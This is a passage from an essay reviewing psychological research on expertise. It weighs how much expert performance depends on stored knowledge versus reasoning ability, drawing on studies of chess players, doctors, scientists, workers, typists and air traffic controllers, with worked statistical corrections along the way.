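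The loss of 600 points applies to positions that the researchers chose because they contained a trap, so it doesn't mean that chess knowledge usually makes experts 600 points worse. The familiar solution is also often good enough, because a player who forces checkmate in five moves still wins the game, even if checkmate in three was possible.

Eye movements suggest how a familiar move keeps players from finding a better one. In another experiment by the same three psychologists, experts said they were searching for a better solution but kept looking at the squares involved in the one they had already found. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found much the same when the familiar move was good but not the best. Players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked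 away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it.

So experts check the answers their memory suggests and reject the clearly bad ones. They are more likely to miss a better answer when the remembered one is good, because they have less reason to keep looking. Stored knowledge would do the most harm in a field where the familiar answer is usually acceptable but a much better one exists.

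### Routine and adaptive experts

Some experts cope better than others when conditions change. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki explained this by distinguishing *routine expertise* from *adaptive expertise*. Routine experts are fast and accurate at familiar tasks but have trouble with new ones. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them or invent others.

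Two bakers might make equally good bread every day, one by following a procedure exactly and the other by knowing what yeast, heat and water do to the dough. Nobody could tell the bakers apart by tasting this bread. If the bakery then gets a different flour, the second baker has some idea what to change.

Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varied, if they were free to experiment, and if the people around them valued understanding as well as quick results. For example, a baker who always has the same ingredients and a queue of customers has little reason to test what happens with less yeast.

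The distinction is useful, but it explains little if adaptive experts can be identified only by seeing who adapts. A proper test would measure people's understanding first and then change the task. The distinction also does not separate experts who rely on knowledge from those who rely on reasoning. The second baker reasons about the new flour using principles, which are also stored knowledge. A baker who lost these principles along with the recipe would have much less to reason from.

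### Scientists outside their own field

Scientists are trained to solve unfamiliar problems, so they should be especially good at adapting. In 1983 Voss, Sherman Tyler and Laurie Yengo asked people to imagine running Soviet agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would raise production. They compared political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists with other specialisms, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

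Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, summarise the results:

| Group | Time spent working out what the problem was | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet specialists | A lot | A few abstract ones | Long |
| Other political scientists | A lot | A few abstract ones | Short |
| Chemists | Little | Many concrete ones | Short |
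| Undergraduates | Little | Many concrete ones | Short |

On these measures, the chemists approached the problem like undergraduates, though they were presumably excellent at reasoning about chemistry. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. It is hard to build a long argument about collective farms without knowing how they work.

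The chemists may also have done better than the comparison suggests. The undergraduates were taking a course on Soviet policy, so they probably knew more about the subject, and the chemists' general ability may have made up for the difference. The measures describe how people approached the problem but don't show whether their proposals would have increased wheat production.

The political scientists who specialised in other areas kept more of their skill because the problem was closer to their own field. They still analysed it as the Soviet specialists did, but they could not support their solutions with long arguments. Like the chess players outside their speciality, they could not use their specialist knowledge but could still use their other knowledge of the field.

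Jan Maarten Schraagen's 1993 experiment measured the quality of people's solutions. Participants had to design a study comparing what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, Pepsi and a shop's own-brand cola. The participants were psychologists who studied the senses, psychologists from other areas, graduate students and undergraduates.

Both groups of established psychologists worked more systematically than the students. They made sure they understood the problem, chose a type of study and then filled in the details, imagining how the study would go. But other specialists judged the sensory psychologists' designs much better. According to Schunn and Anderson, the other psychologists' designs were perfectly logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

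This may be what expert reasoning looks like without specialist knowledge, sensible in outline but with mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Suppose one cola leaves an aftertaste that changes the flavour of the next. A psychologist who has never run a tasting study might not allow enough time between drinks, and could not work out how long to wait by reasoning alone. They could find out by running a small trial, but Schraagen's task did not allow this.

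Schunn and Anderson noticed that neither earlier study let people test an idea and improve it, as real scientists do, so they built a simulated laboratory that did. Participants had to find out why people remember things better when they space out their study sessions. They chose values for six variables, such as the number of repetitions and the delay before the test, then predicted the results, saw the actual results and designed another experiment.

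Ten of the participants were psychologists, four of whom studied memory. These four had published about as many journal articles as the other six, 41 on average compared with 36, but they averaged 20 works on memory and the others 1.5. The other 30 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon, a selective American university. Schunn and Anderson divided the students by their scores on the mathematics part of a university admissions test, to see whether general ability could account for any difference between students and psychologists.

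They also sorted the skills by how much knowledge about memory each required. Holding irrelevant variables constant and ignoring tiny differences in the data are useful in any science. Avoiding a test so easy that nearly everyone gets full marks requires some idea of how much people will remember.

The results suggested that psychologists use many general skills to design and interpret experiments, and that bright, motivated undergraduates lack many of them. Expertise in science therefore includes more than knowledge of one narrow field. But intelligence alone doesn't seem to supply these general skills, since the students were bright. The psychologists probably learned them during years of research, so part of what they can use in another field is knowledge of how to do science.

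The problem also favoured outsiders. Schunn and Anderson chose one that was free of jargon and easy for a novice to understand, and they explained the two competing theories before the task began. Someone entering a new field would normally have to learn the jargon and the theories first. With only ten psychologists, the study could have missed fairly large differences between the memory researchers and the others.

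### Doctors from one case to the next

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues studied how physicians diagnose patients, hoping to find a method they could teach to students. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes what they and other researchers found. Physicians thought of one or a few possible diagnoses early on, then looked for information that would confirm or rule them out. Medical students did the same, but the physicians' first guesses were better.

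The researchers also found that doing well on one case did not predict doing well on another, which Elstein called *content specificity*. Later studies found the same even for cases within one specialty. Schmidt and Mamede conclude that knowledge, rather than any particular reasoning process, determines expert performance. Gruppen (2016) similarly argues in *Clinical Reasoning* that courses in clinical reasoning work mostly by teaching medical knowledge.

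One course, for example, trained medical students to diagnose a set of diseases by working through cases. The students had richer *illness scripts*, or mental scenarios of how a disease arises, develops and shows itself, for these diseases than for similarly common ones. *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training* reports that students' scores on the course examination correlated at 0.57 with how accurately they later diagnosed the diseases taught, but at 0.09 with their accuracy on the other diseases. The scores therefore accounted for 33% of the variance in accuracy on the taught diseases and less than 1% on the others. If the examination had mainly measured a general skill at diagnosis, it should have predicted accuracy on both.

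Process may still matter to expert performance. Students and physicians both tested possible diagnoses against the evidence, so this method could not explain the difference between them, but it may be essential to both. Doctors have also passed through years of selection, so they probably differ less in reasoning ability than people in general do. Such a narrow range of ability in a sample weakens any correlation between reasoning ability and performance, an effect called *range restriction*.

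Missing knowledge cannot explain all of the inconsistency either. Gruppen reports that doctors are inconsistent even on two cases with the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses the first case correctly must know something about the disease. They may fail to recognise it in the second patient because it looks different, which would mean that their knowledge is very specific. But Gruppen also mentions fatigue, stress and recently seen patients, which can change a doctor's performance without changing what they know.

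Finally, one case is a very short test. If the correlation between any two cases is *r*, a standard formula gives the correlation between a doctor's average on *k* cases and their average on *k* others:

correlation = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If *r* is only 0.1, success on one case barely predicts success on the next, but the correlation between scores on two sets of cases is 0.53 with 10 cases in each set and 0.82 with 40. Doctors can therefore differ in large and stable ways that single cases hardly reveal. A doctor who does well across 40 cases may reason better than colleagues or may know about more diseases, and we can't tell which from the diagnoses alone.

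## Correlations between intelligence, practice and expert performance

Researchers can use intelligence tests to check directly whether the best performers in a field reason better than the rest. Chess again has the cleanest data. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found that chess skill had a small positive correlation with each of the four broad cognitive abilities they examined.

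| Ability and group | Correlation with chess skill | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf), everyone | 0.24 | 6% |
| Crystallized knowledge (Gc), everyone | 0.22 | 5% |
| Short-term and working memory, everyone | 0.25 | 6% |
| Processing speed, everyone | 0.24 | 6% |
| Gf, unranked players | 0.32 | 10% |
| Gf, ranked players | 0.14 | 2% |
| Gf, samples with an average age under 18 | 0.32 | 10% |
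| Gf, adult samples | 0.11 | 1% |

Among ranked players, the correlation of 0.14 between fluid reasoning and rating corresponds to a very small difference in results. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, so one standard deviation more fluid reasoning (15 points on an IQ scale) goes with about 21 more rating points. A 21-point lead over an opponent raises a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.53.

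The 5% for Gc is no guide to the value of chess knowledge, which Gc tests leave out.

Chess skill correlated most strongly with scores on numerical tests (0.35) and much less with scores on visuospatial tests (0.13). The weak visuospatial correlation is surprising because players have to picture positions that aren't on the board. Roland Grabner, a psychologist quoted in the University of Graz's *Wer gewinnt das Spiel der Könige*, suggests that numerically able players are better at calculating moves. He may be right, but the correlation can't confirm this because numerical tests don't measure how players search for moves.

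The fall in the correlation from 0.32 for unranked players to 0.14 for ranked players fits the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis, which predicts that experienced players depend less on general ability. But every adult in these studies was ranked and most of the children were not, so the effects of skill and age are hard to separate. Skill was also measured differently in the two groups. Ranked players had tournament ratings, while nearly all the unranked players took a chess test, and scores on a test that includes puzzles may depend more on reasoning than tournament results do. The correlation for ranked children was 0.27, closer to the figure for unranked players than to the 0.11 for ranked adults. This hints that age is the cause, though the 95% confidence interval for ranked children runs from −0.04 to 0.53.

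### Range restriction

The correlation may also be lower among ranked players because their reasoning ability varies less. Suppose that scores in the whole population have a standard deviation of 100, and that one standard deviation more reasoning ability adds 21 points. The correlation is then 0.21. In a group whose reasoning ability varies only two-thirds as much, each unit of ability still adds as many points as before, but one standard deviation adds only 14. If everything else that affects the score varies as much as it did, the correlation falls to about 0.14.

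Psychologists use a standard formula to reverse this:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here *U* is the population's standard deviation divided by the sample's. If *r* is 0.14 and *U* is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.21 and the bottom is 1.01, so the corrected correlation is about 0.21. The variance explained doubles, from 2% to 4%.

In the chess studies, the ratings varied too little, with a standard deviation of 148 points compared with 200 among rated players in general. IQ scores had a standard deviation of 14.8, almost the same as the general population's 15. The formula works for either variable if selection acted directly on it. With *U* at 200/148, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.19, which closes only about a quarter of the gap with the correlation for unranked players.

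To close the whole gap, the standard deviation of the population's ratings would have to be about 350 points. That much variation is possible, because people who merely know the rules must vary more in strength than tournament players do. But most of the unranked players had no ratings, so we don't know how much their strength varied.

Even a perfect correction would not show how much reasoning experts need. Suppose that nobody becomes a master without at least average fluid reasoning, and that reasoning above that level makes no difference. The correlation among masters is then zero, and the formula leaves it at zero, however narrow the sample. Yet every master needed the reasoning, just as everyone needed R in the K × R example. The corrected correlation doesn't reflect this need because the formula assumes that one straight line relates reasoning to performance for everybody, including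 people who never got into the sample.

Comparing players with non-players is a better way to look for such a minimum. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Chess training seems to do little for general ability, so the more likely explanation is that brighter people take up the game or stay with it. In *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025) also found that 25 players did better than 25 non-players on a planning puzzle and on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

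Half a standard deviation is a modest advantage. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen chess player outscores a randomly chosen non-player only 64% of the time. In 1927, Soviet psychologists found no difference in general intelligence between eight grandmasters and a control group. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but there is little sign that chess demands exceptional reasoning, at least of the kind intelligence tests measure.

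### Intelligence and practice in the same players

Studies of intelligence or practice usually measure only one of the two. In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured both in 57 children from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire, who had been playing for about four years. The children took four parts of a standard intelligence test and kept diaries of their practice for half a year. They and their parents also estimated how much time the children had spent on chess.

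Age and sex explained about 40% of the variance in scores on a 55-item chess test. Adding IQ raised this to about 55%, and adding practice raised it to 86%. Practice was the strongest predictor, but IQ still helped to predict scores when practice was included. Digit span (repeating lists of numbers) and a test of processing speed predicted chess skill better than a test of copying patterns with blocks.

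Among the 23 strongest children, all boys who played in competitions, IQ correlated −0.51 with chess rating, so the brighter boys tended to be weaker players. They also tended to have practised less. IQ correlated −0.44 with practice, and practice correlated 0.69 with rating.

Selecting people for their skill can make intelligence and practice appear negatively correlated. Suppose a team takes any child whose IQ points above 100, plus one point per 100 hours of practice, total at least 40. A child with an IQ of 110 needs 3,000 hours of practice to get in, while one with an IQ of 130 needs only 1,000. Within the team, the brighter children will tend to have practised less, even if IQ and practice are unrelated outside it.

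That could explain the link between IQ and practice, but it wouldn't normally make the brighter members worse players. Holding practice constant shrinks the correlation between IQ and rating from −0.51 to −0.32, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance in a group of 23. When Bilalić and colleagues used the chess test instead of ratings, the correlation for the same boys was only −0.21. These results don't show that intelligence harms strong players.

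The elite boys had an average IQ of 133, compared with 114 for the other young club players, and none of the elite scored below 108. Within the elite group, however, IQ didn't predict which boys played best. A psychologist who tested only the elite would have missed the difference between the groups.

These children were measured at one point in their chess careers. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, used 22 years of ratings for 90 Austrian players. More intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, improving faster and reaching a higher peak. This corresponds to a positive *d*, the rich-get-richer pattern, in the earlier equation for knowledge and ability, with practice in place of knowledge.

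In *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, Hess reports that practice explained 34% of the variance in chess ratings and intelligence explained 5%. A model that let them interact explained about 47%, more than the 39% they explained separately. If intelligence makes practice more productive, some of the variance depends on both together, and there is no single way to divide it between them.

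In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), the statistician Bruno Wiesend objects to the whole analysis. He points out that the players took the intelligence test only once, and that the number of tournament games was the only measure of practice. Players who are already strong may enter more tournaments. The model also treated repeated ratings of the same player as if they came from different people. When Wiesend fitted a separate curve for each player in a sample of 90 Germans, playing more games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood.

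The objection about repeated ratings is serious. The study had about 1,800 ratings, roughly 20 per player, but only 90 IQ scores, so treating the ratings as independent makes the effect of intelligence look far more certain than it is. However, the German data contained no IQ scores, so Wiesend's analysis could not show whether brighter players gain more from practice. The finding is plausible but needs another test. The journal declined to publish Wiesend's comment.

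*Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*, by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues, tested 51 university students with between six and 24 months of basic training (described in Petrova, 2026, *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*). The students saw chess positions for five seconds and rebuilt them, as in Chase and Simon's experiment. They also took general tests of working memory, planning, flexibility and mental rotation. Recall of real positions explained 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings, and none of the general tests significantly improved the prediction.

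A 35% share of the variance means a correlation of about 0.59. With 51 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 55%. Students who had played for two years would probably both recall more and play better than those who had played for six months, so recall may partly reflect experience. The ratings also came from ten chess puzzles, which resemble remembering a chess position much more than moving discs between pegs. The result shows that stored patterns are correlated with skill very early on, but not that beginners choose moves by recognition instead of search, because nobody measured their search.

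### How much does deliberate practice explain?

The case for practice goes back to a 1993 study in which Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students how much they had practised alone. By the age of 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The psychologists concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among elite performers.

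In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) analysed 88 studies covering 11,135 people to estimate how much of the variance in performance deliberate practice explains. According to the corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), it explained 24% in games (previously 26%), 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions, or 14% overall. It explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

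Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) found in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* that deliberate practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Range restriction must account for some of this, since everyone at national level has trained hard. The result is still a problem for the 1993 claim, which explicitly included elite performers.

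Ericsson's main answer was that his critics had counted the wrong activities. Ericsson (2016) complained that the sports analysis included group activities, competitions and even watching games on television. He defined deliberate practice as work that a teacher designs for one student, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) set criteria that allowed some self-directed practice and discarded the studies that didn't meet them. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement.

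That correction makes an enormous difference. People misremember how much they practised, and one performance is an imperfect measure of skill, so the raw correlation is too low. To correct the variance explained, one divides it by the reliability of both measures, where 1 would be perfect:

corrected share = raw share / (reliability of practice × reliability of performance)

A correction for measurement error raises 29% to 61% only if the two reliabilities multiply to about 0.48. Hambrick and colleagues put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.80, so the reliability of the performance measure would have to be about 0.59. Chess ratings are much more reliable than that. With reliabilities of 0.80 for practice and 0.90 for performance, 29% becomes 40%. A figure of 61% may suit fields where performance is hard to measure, but it is probably too high for chess.

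The argument over definitions became bitter. In their reply, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), the critics accused Ericsson of contradictions and errors. Hambrick and colleagues later showed that he had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several he had once cited in support of his own theory. They also quoted him saying in some places that a teacher must design the practice and in others that performers can design it themselves. In his last reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson maintained that his definition had not changed.

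Ericsson was right that a broad definition of practice can hide the effect of the best training. But he can't discard studies for failing a standard he didn't apply when their results supported his view. Both sides' figures show that practice matters a great deal and that people who have practised equally still differ in performance.

A broader measure of experience can explain more of the variation in chess skill. Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalysed data on 377 players rated from about 1150 to 2650. Study, tournament play, chess books owned, instruction and the age at which players became serious about chess together explained 63% of the variance in peak ratings. This figure is higher partly because the method removes random measurement error and the players varied more than usual. Owning chess books is also partly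 a result of being good at chess.

These percentages don't measure how much of the variance in performance is due to knowledge. Practice improves search as well as memory, as the four-in-a-row experiment suggested, so some of its effect is on reasoning within the field. People also learn different amounts from an hour of practice, so some of the variance that practice leaves unexplained is due to knowledge. In a study of 90 players from a Buenos Aires chess club, the time needed to become a master ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours, but the fastest master may well have known as much chess as the slowest.

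### Ability and job knowledge at work

Some studies of job performance have the advantage of measuring what workers knew as well as how long they had worked. In 1986 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Alice Outerbridge analysed data on 1,474 American soldiers in four jobs, including cook and tank crewman. The data covered the soldiers' general ability, experience, job knowledge and performance on samples of the work.

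They used path analysis, which starts from a diagram of what causes what and estimates the size of each effect. Suppose that one standard deviation more ability raises job knowledge by 0.5 standard deviations, and one standard deviation more job knowledge raises performance by 0.7. Ability then raises performance by 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, through knowledge. If its direct effect is 0.1, the total effect is 0.45, and 78% of it comes through knowledge.

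Broadly, job knowledge had the strongest effect on how well the soldiers did their work. Ability and experience both helped mainly by increasing that knowledge.

This is some of the best evidence that able people become good at a job largely by learning it better. But the researchers assumed which variables caused which, and the data can't prove them right. Soldiers who reason well may score higher on a written test than their working knowledge warrants, in which case some of the effect of ability would be wrongly attributed to knowledge. The small direct effect of ability also applies only to soldiers who already knew something about their jobs.

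Burgoyne and colleagues cite several studies in which general ability predicted performance as well among experienced workers as among newer ones. If ability works mainly through learning, one might expect its effect to fade once everyone has learned the job. But perhaps workers keep having new things to learn, whereas the rules of chess stay the same. Or perhaps able workers keep the lead in knowledge that they built up early on.

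Most of this research used tests of general ability, which mix reasoning with schooling. In a 2011 doctoral thesis, Bennett Postlethwaite separated the two, using more than 400 studies from the previous hundred years. Tests of acquired knowledge (Gc) predicted job performance better than tests of reasoning (Gf), with corrected correlations of 0.49 and 0.27, or 24% and 7% of the variance. Gc tests also predicted grades and success in training better.

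Gc tests barely measure job knowledge, so this result doesn't show that knowledge matters more than reasoning at work. A more likely explanation is that vocabulary reflects how well someone has learned in the past, including how much effort they made, and so predicts how well they will learn a job. Being able to read and follow instructions also helps in many jobs.

Researchers disagree about the size of these correlations because they correct for range restriction differently. For decades the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance was Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51, or 26% of the variance. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens lowered it to 0.31, or 10%. They estimated 0.40, or 16%, for tests of job knowledge, though employers can use those only with people who have already learned the work.

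Most of the underlying studies tested current employees. Earlier researchers had used a small number of studies to estimate how much hiring narrows the spread of ability, then used that estimate to correct the results of all the others. Sackett and his co-authors argued that this was usually a mistake, because the employees in those other studies had not got their jobs by passing the test being studied, so their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that employers also select for ability indirectly, through interviews and qualifications, and that workers who struggle tend to leave.

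If employees vary two-thirds as much as applicants, a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 after correction, and the variance explained rises from 6% to 13%. If they vary as much as applicants, no correction is needed. Sackett's side is right that researchers shouldn't automatically apply a correction from one set of studies to another, but making no correction is also a guess when nobody has measured the applicants.

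### Investment theory

Cattell proposed *investment theory* to explain why reasoning and knowledge are correlated. In this theory, people use their fluid ability to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallized ability. How much someone knows now therefore depends on how well they could reason in earlier years, how much time they spent learning, and how interested they were in it.

A simple version of the theory shows why correlations among experts are easy to misread. In this version, knowledge equals reasoning multiplied by hours of study, and performance depends only on knowledge. Someone with a reasoning score of 1.2 who studies for 5,000 hours gains 6,000 units of knowledge. Someone with a score of 1.0 needs 6,000 hours to gain the same amount, and the two then perform equally well. Reasoning makes no difference to performance among people with equal knowledge, even though nobody with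 a reasoning score of zero would have learned anything.

Researchers who hold knowledge constant and find that reasoning adds little may therefore have removed from their analysis the main way reasoning helps. Studying only people who have reached a high standard can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice.

Ackerman extended the theory to adults' specialist knowledge. Children study roughly the same subjects at school, so a vocabulary test is a fair measure of what they have learned, but adults choose what to study. Ackerman proposed that reasoning ability, personality and interests together determine what a person learns, so of two people who reason equally well, one may become an expert chef and the other an expert chemist. In his "dark matter" study, 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 took knowledge tests in many subjects. The middle-aged adults generally knew more than the younger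 ones, although fluid reasoning declines with age. Gc predicted most kinds of knowledge better than Gf did, and interests helped to predict which subjects people knew.

This fits the idea of investment, but a study at one point in time can't show that reasoning came first. Studies that follow people over time have had mixed results. In 2004 Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle analysed repeated tests of 672 children and young adults. Fluid reasoning didn't predict later growth in Gc, contrary to Cattell's theory, but it did predict growth in academic achievement, including mathematics. In 2013 Helen Christensen and colleagues reported that fluid intelligence didn't drive knowledge acquisition in adults (*The Getting of Wisdom: Fluid Intelligence Does Not Drive Knowledge Acquisition*).

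The negative results are evidence against a simple version of the theory in which better reasoners always pull further ahead in general knowledge. They are weaker evidence against Ackerman's version, because a study that uses Gc to measure growth in knowledge would miss most of what adults learn in their own fields. Vaci and colleagues' study of chess players is closer to a proper test, since ratings reflect skill in the field the players had invested in, but it has the problems Wiesend identified. Education may also improve reasoning, so the influence may run both ways.

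If the theory is roughly right, people may use reasoning to build expertise that later depends mostly on knowledge. A weak correlation between reasoning and performance among experts would then be a poor basis for predicting how they would do if they lost that knowledge, because they would have to learn again, and reasoning would matter as much as it did the first time.

Two experts who perform equally well today could also differ greatly in how fast they recover. At 20 hours of practice a week, the quickest master in the Buenos Aires study would need about three years to repeat the original training and the slowest almost 23, a difference that their ratings alone would not show. Some of that difference surely came from teaching, starting age and faulty memories of practice rather than reasoning.

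## Ageing and brain injury: cases where knowledge and reasoning come apart

Correlational studies compare people who differ in many ways at once. Ageing and brain injury change a single person, and they sometimes lower reasoning ability while leaving knowledge largely intact, or the reverse. If an expert loses much of their reasoning ability but works as well as before, the work may not have depended much on that ability. If they keep the ability but lose the knowledge, a fall in performance suggests how much the work depended on that knowledge.

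This inference is less safe than it sounds, because an expert can lose reasoning ability while gaining knowledge. Suppose again that performance is K × R. If R falls by 20% between the ages of 30 and 60 while K rises by 25%, performance doesn't change, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Yet reasoning matters as much at 60 as it did at 30. To find out whether knowledge has made up for a loss, researchers have to study how older experts do the task as well as measure their performance.

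### Age curves

Processing speed, memory and abstract reasoning tend to start declining in young adulthood, while vocabulary and specialist knowledge peak later and may keep growing throughout adult life, as Blanch and Martínez (2023) summarise in *Age and skill in chess*. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples* reports that older participants had worse working memory and slower processing but better vocabularies.

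Comparisons like these are *cross-sectional*, meaning researchers test people of different ages at about the same time. The older people also grew up in an earlier period, which can also affect their scores. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade during much of the twentieth century. At that rate, 70-year-olds would score 12 points below 30-year-olds tested on the same day, even if nobody's score changed with age. Growing up earlier is less likely to explain the older people's better vocabulary, because earlier generations usually had less schooling.

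*Longitudinal* studies avoid this problem by testing the same people repeatedly, and they usually find that decline starts later. But people get better at tests they have taken before, and those in poor health tend to drop out, so these studies can underestimate the decline. The real decline in fluid reasoning probably lies between the two estimates.

### Typists who read further ahead

In 1984 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse published two studies of typists aged 19 to 72, whose speeds ranged from 17 to 104 words a minute. The older typists were slower at tapping and at pressing the correct key in response to a signal, but they typed as fast as the younger ones.

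Older typists seem to have managed this by reading further ahead. Salthouse measured each typist's *eye-hand span*, which CogSci Summaries describes as the amount of upcoming text a typist needs to see to type at their normal speed. Faster typists had larger spans, and older typists were more sensitive than younger ones to characters further along the line.

At 60 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, a typist presses five keys a second. If it takes 0.6 seconds to turn a letter on the page into a keystroke, the typist must start work on each letter three letters in advance. If age slows this to 0.8 seconds, the typist can keep the same speed by starting four letters in advance.

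In 1993 Elizabeth Bosman reported evidence that low-skilled older typists were slower both at choosing which key to press and at pressing it, while highly skilled older typists were slower only at choosing. That fits Salthouse's explanation, since reading ahead gives typists more time to choose. Typing clearly shows compensation, but it depends much more on speed than on reasoning, so it is weak evidence about work that needs a lot of thought.

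### Older chess players

In 1981, Charness found that older chess players remembered positions less well than younger players with the same rating. But the older players chose equally good moves, and they considered fewer possibilities before choosing.

Comparing older and younger chess players with equal ratings can't show whether skill declines with age, because the players were chosen to be about equally good. A 65-year-old rated 2000 may have been rated 2200 at 35. The comparison can only show whether older and younger players reach the same standard in different ways.

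*Meta-analysis of age and skill effects on recalling chess positions* (Moxley and Charness, 2013) pooled the few studies that had measured both age and skill. Age lowered performance and skill raised it, both in recalling positions and in choosing moves. The two effects were about equally strong for recall, but skill mattered much more than age for choosing moves.

A chess player's recall score partly reflects age. An older master may still have the patterns in long-term memory but be too slow to recognise and retain them during a five-second look. This is another reason not to treat recall as a direct measure of what a player knows.

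Blanch and Martínez used data from 259 players, aged up to 78, at a Dutch tournament in 1998. The players had up to 30 seconds to choose each move and 15 seconds to answer each question about chess. Blanch and Martínez scored the responses once for accuracy alone and once for accuracy and speed together, giving each correct response one point for every second left. Age was a greater disadvantage in choosing moves when the score included speed.

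Older players also tended to score lower on the knowledge questions, even after Blanch and Martínez allowed for their ratings. This is evidence against the idea that older players keep up by knowing more, but it is weak evidence, because there were only 15 questions and the reliability of the three parts of the test was between 0.33 and 0.41. The time limits may also explain why older players did worse on the tests than younger players with equal ratings, because tournament games give them much longer to think.

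### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a harder test of whether knowledge can make up for slower thinking, because controllers can't take extra time when two planes are converging. Controllers in the United States have to stop at 56, but Canadians can work until 65, so Ashley Nunes and Arthur Kramer tested Canadian controllers to find out whether the older ones could still do the job.

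*Controllers* (Wood, 2009) describes the study, which included 36 air traffic controllers and 36 people of similar age and education who had never done the work. Each group had 18 older and 18 younger people. The older controllers averaged 57 years of age and 34 years of experience, and the younger ones 24 years of age and nearly two years of experience. Everyone took general tests of mental ability and completed four simulated control tasks, which ranged from noticing that two planes were on course to collide to managing all the traffic in a sector.

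The older controllers showed the usual decline on most of the general tests. But they performed about as well as the younger controllers on the simulations while issuing fewer commands, and their experience helped most on the most complex tasks. The University of Illinois' *Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks* reports that the older non-controllers did badly on the simulations, so the tasks were probably hard enough for age to matter.

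But the younger controllers had been in the job for less than two years and probably had a lot left to learn, so the study compared fast thinkers who knew little with slower thinkers who knew a great deal. A group of 35-year-olds with ten years of experience might have done better than both groups.

In *Scientific Evaluation of the Impact of an Increase in the Retirement Age*, Baumgartner, Cabon and colleagues (2024) tested 64 Swiss air traffic controllers aged 28 to 59. On general tests, including one of fluid reasoning, the older controllers were as accurate as the younger ones but often slower. In a simulation of air traffic control, they were slower and performed worse. The youngest group was aged 28 to 36, and most of its members had probably been working for several years. Simulations also differ between studies, and experts can use their knowledge only if the simulation resembles the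 job closely enough.

A much larger American study also found a drop among the oldest controllers. Heil (1999), in *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Chronological Age and Indicators*, analysed results from 828 controllers. They took a computer test of their technical skills, and colleagues and supervisors rated their work on a seven-point scale.

| Age | Controllers | Average test score | Average rating |
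|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or younger | 144 | 189.1 | 4.98 |
| 32–37 | 391 | 192.5 | 5.10 |
| 38–43 | 197 | 193.4 | 5.22 |
| 44–49 | 59 | 190.5 | 5.44 |
| 50 or older | 30 | 178.5 | 4.75 |

The test scores had a standard deviation of 14.3, so the oldest group scored about one standard deviation below the best group. That gap is too large to put down to chance, even though the oldest group had only 30 people. However, the test used unfamiliar airspace and gave controllers 25 seconds per question, which favours quick thinking over local knowledge. The ratings, which reflect work in the controllers' own sectors, peaked later than the test scores, as one would expect if local knowledge helped older controllers. Colleagues may also have rated experienced people generously.

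All these studies could miss some of the effects of ageing because poor performers leave. Suppose that every controller loses half a standard deviation of skill by the age of 57, and that the weakest 30% have left by then. If skill is normally distributed, those who remain will be about as good on average as the whole group was when young. A researcher who compared them with young controllers would find almost no difference.

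Selection on entry to the profession can also mislead. Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues (2016), in *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies*, found that trainee controllers were better than students at switching between tasks and ignoring distractions, but already had this advantage before their training. Nunes and Kramer's older controllers did no better than other people their age on simple mental tests, so unusual general ability can't easily explain their results, though they may still have been unusually good at the job.

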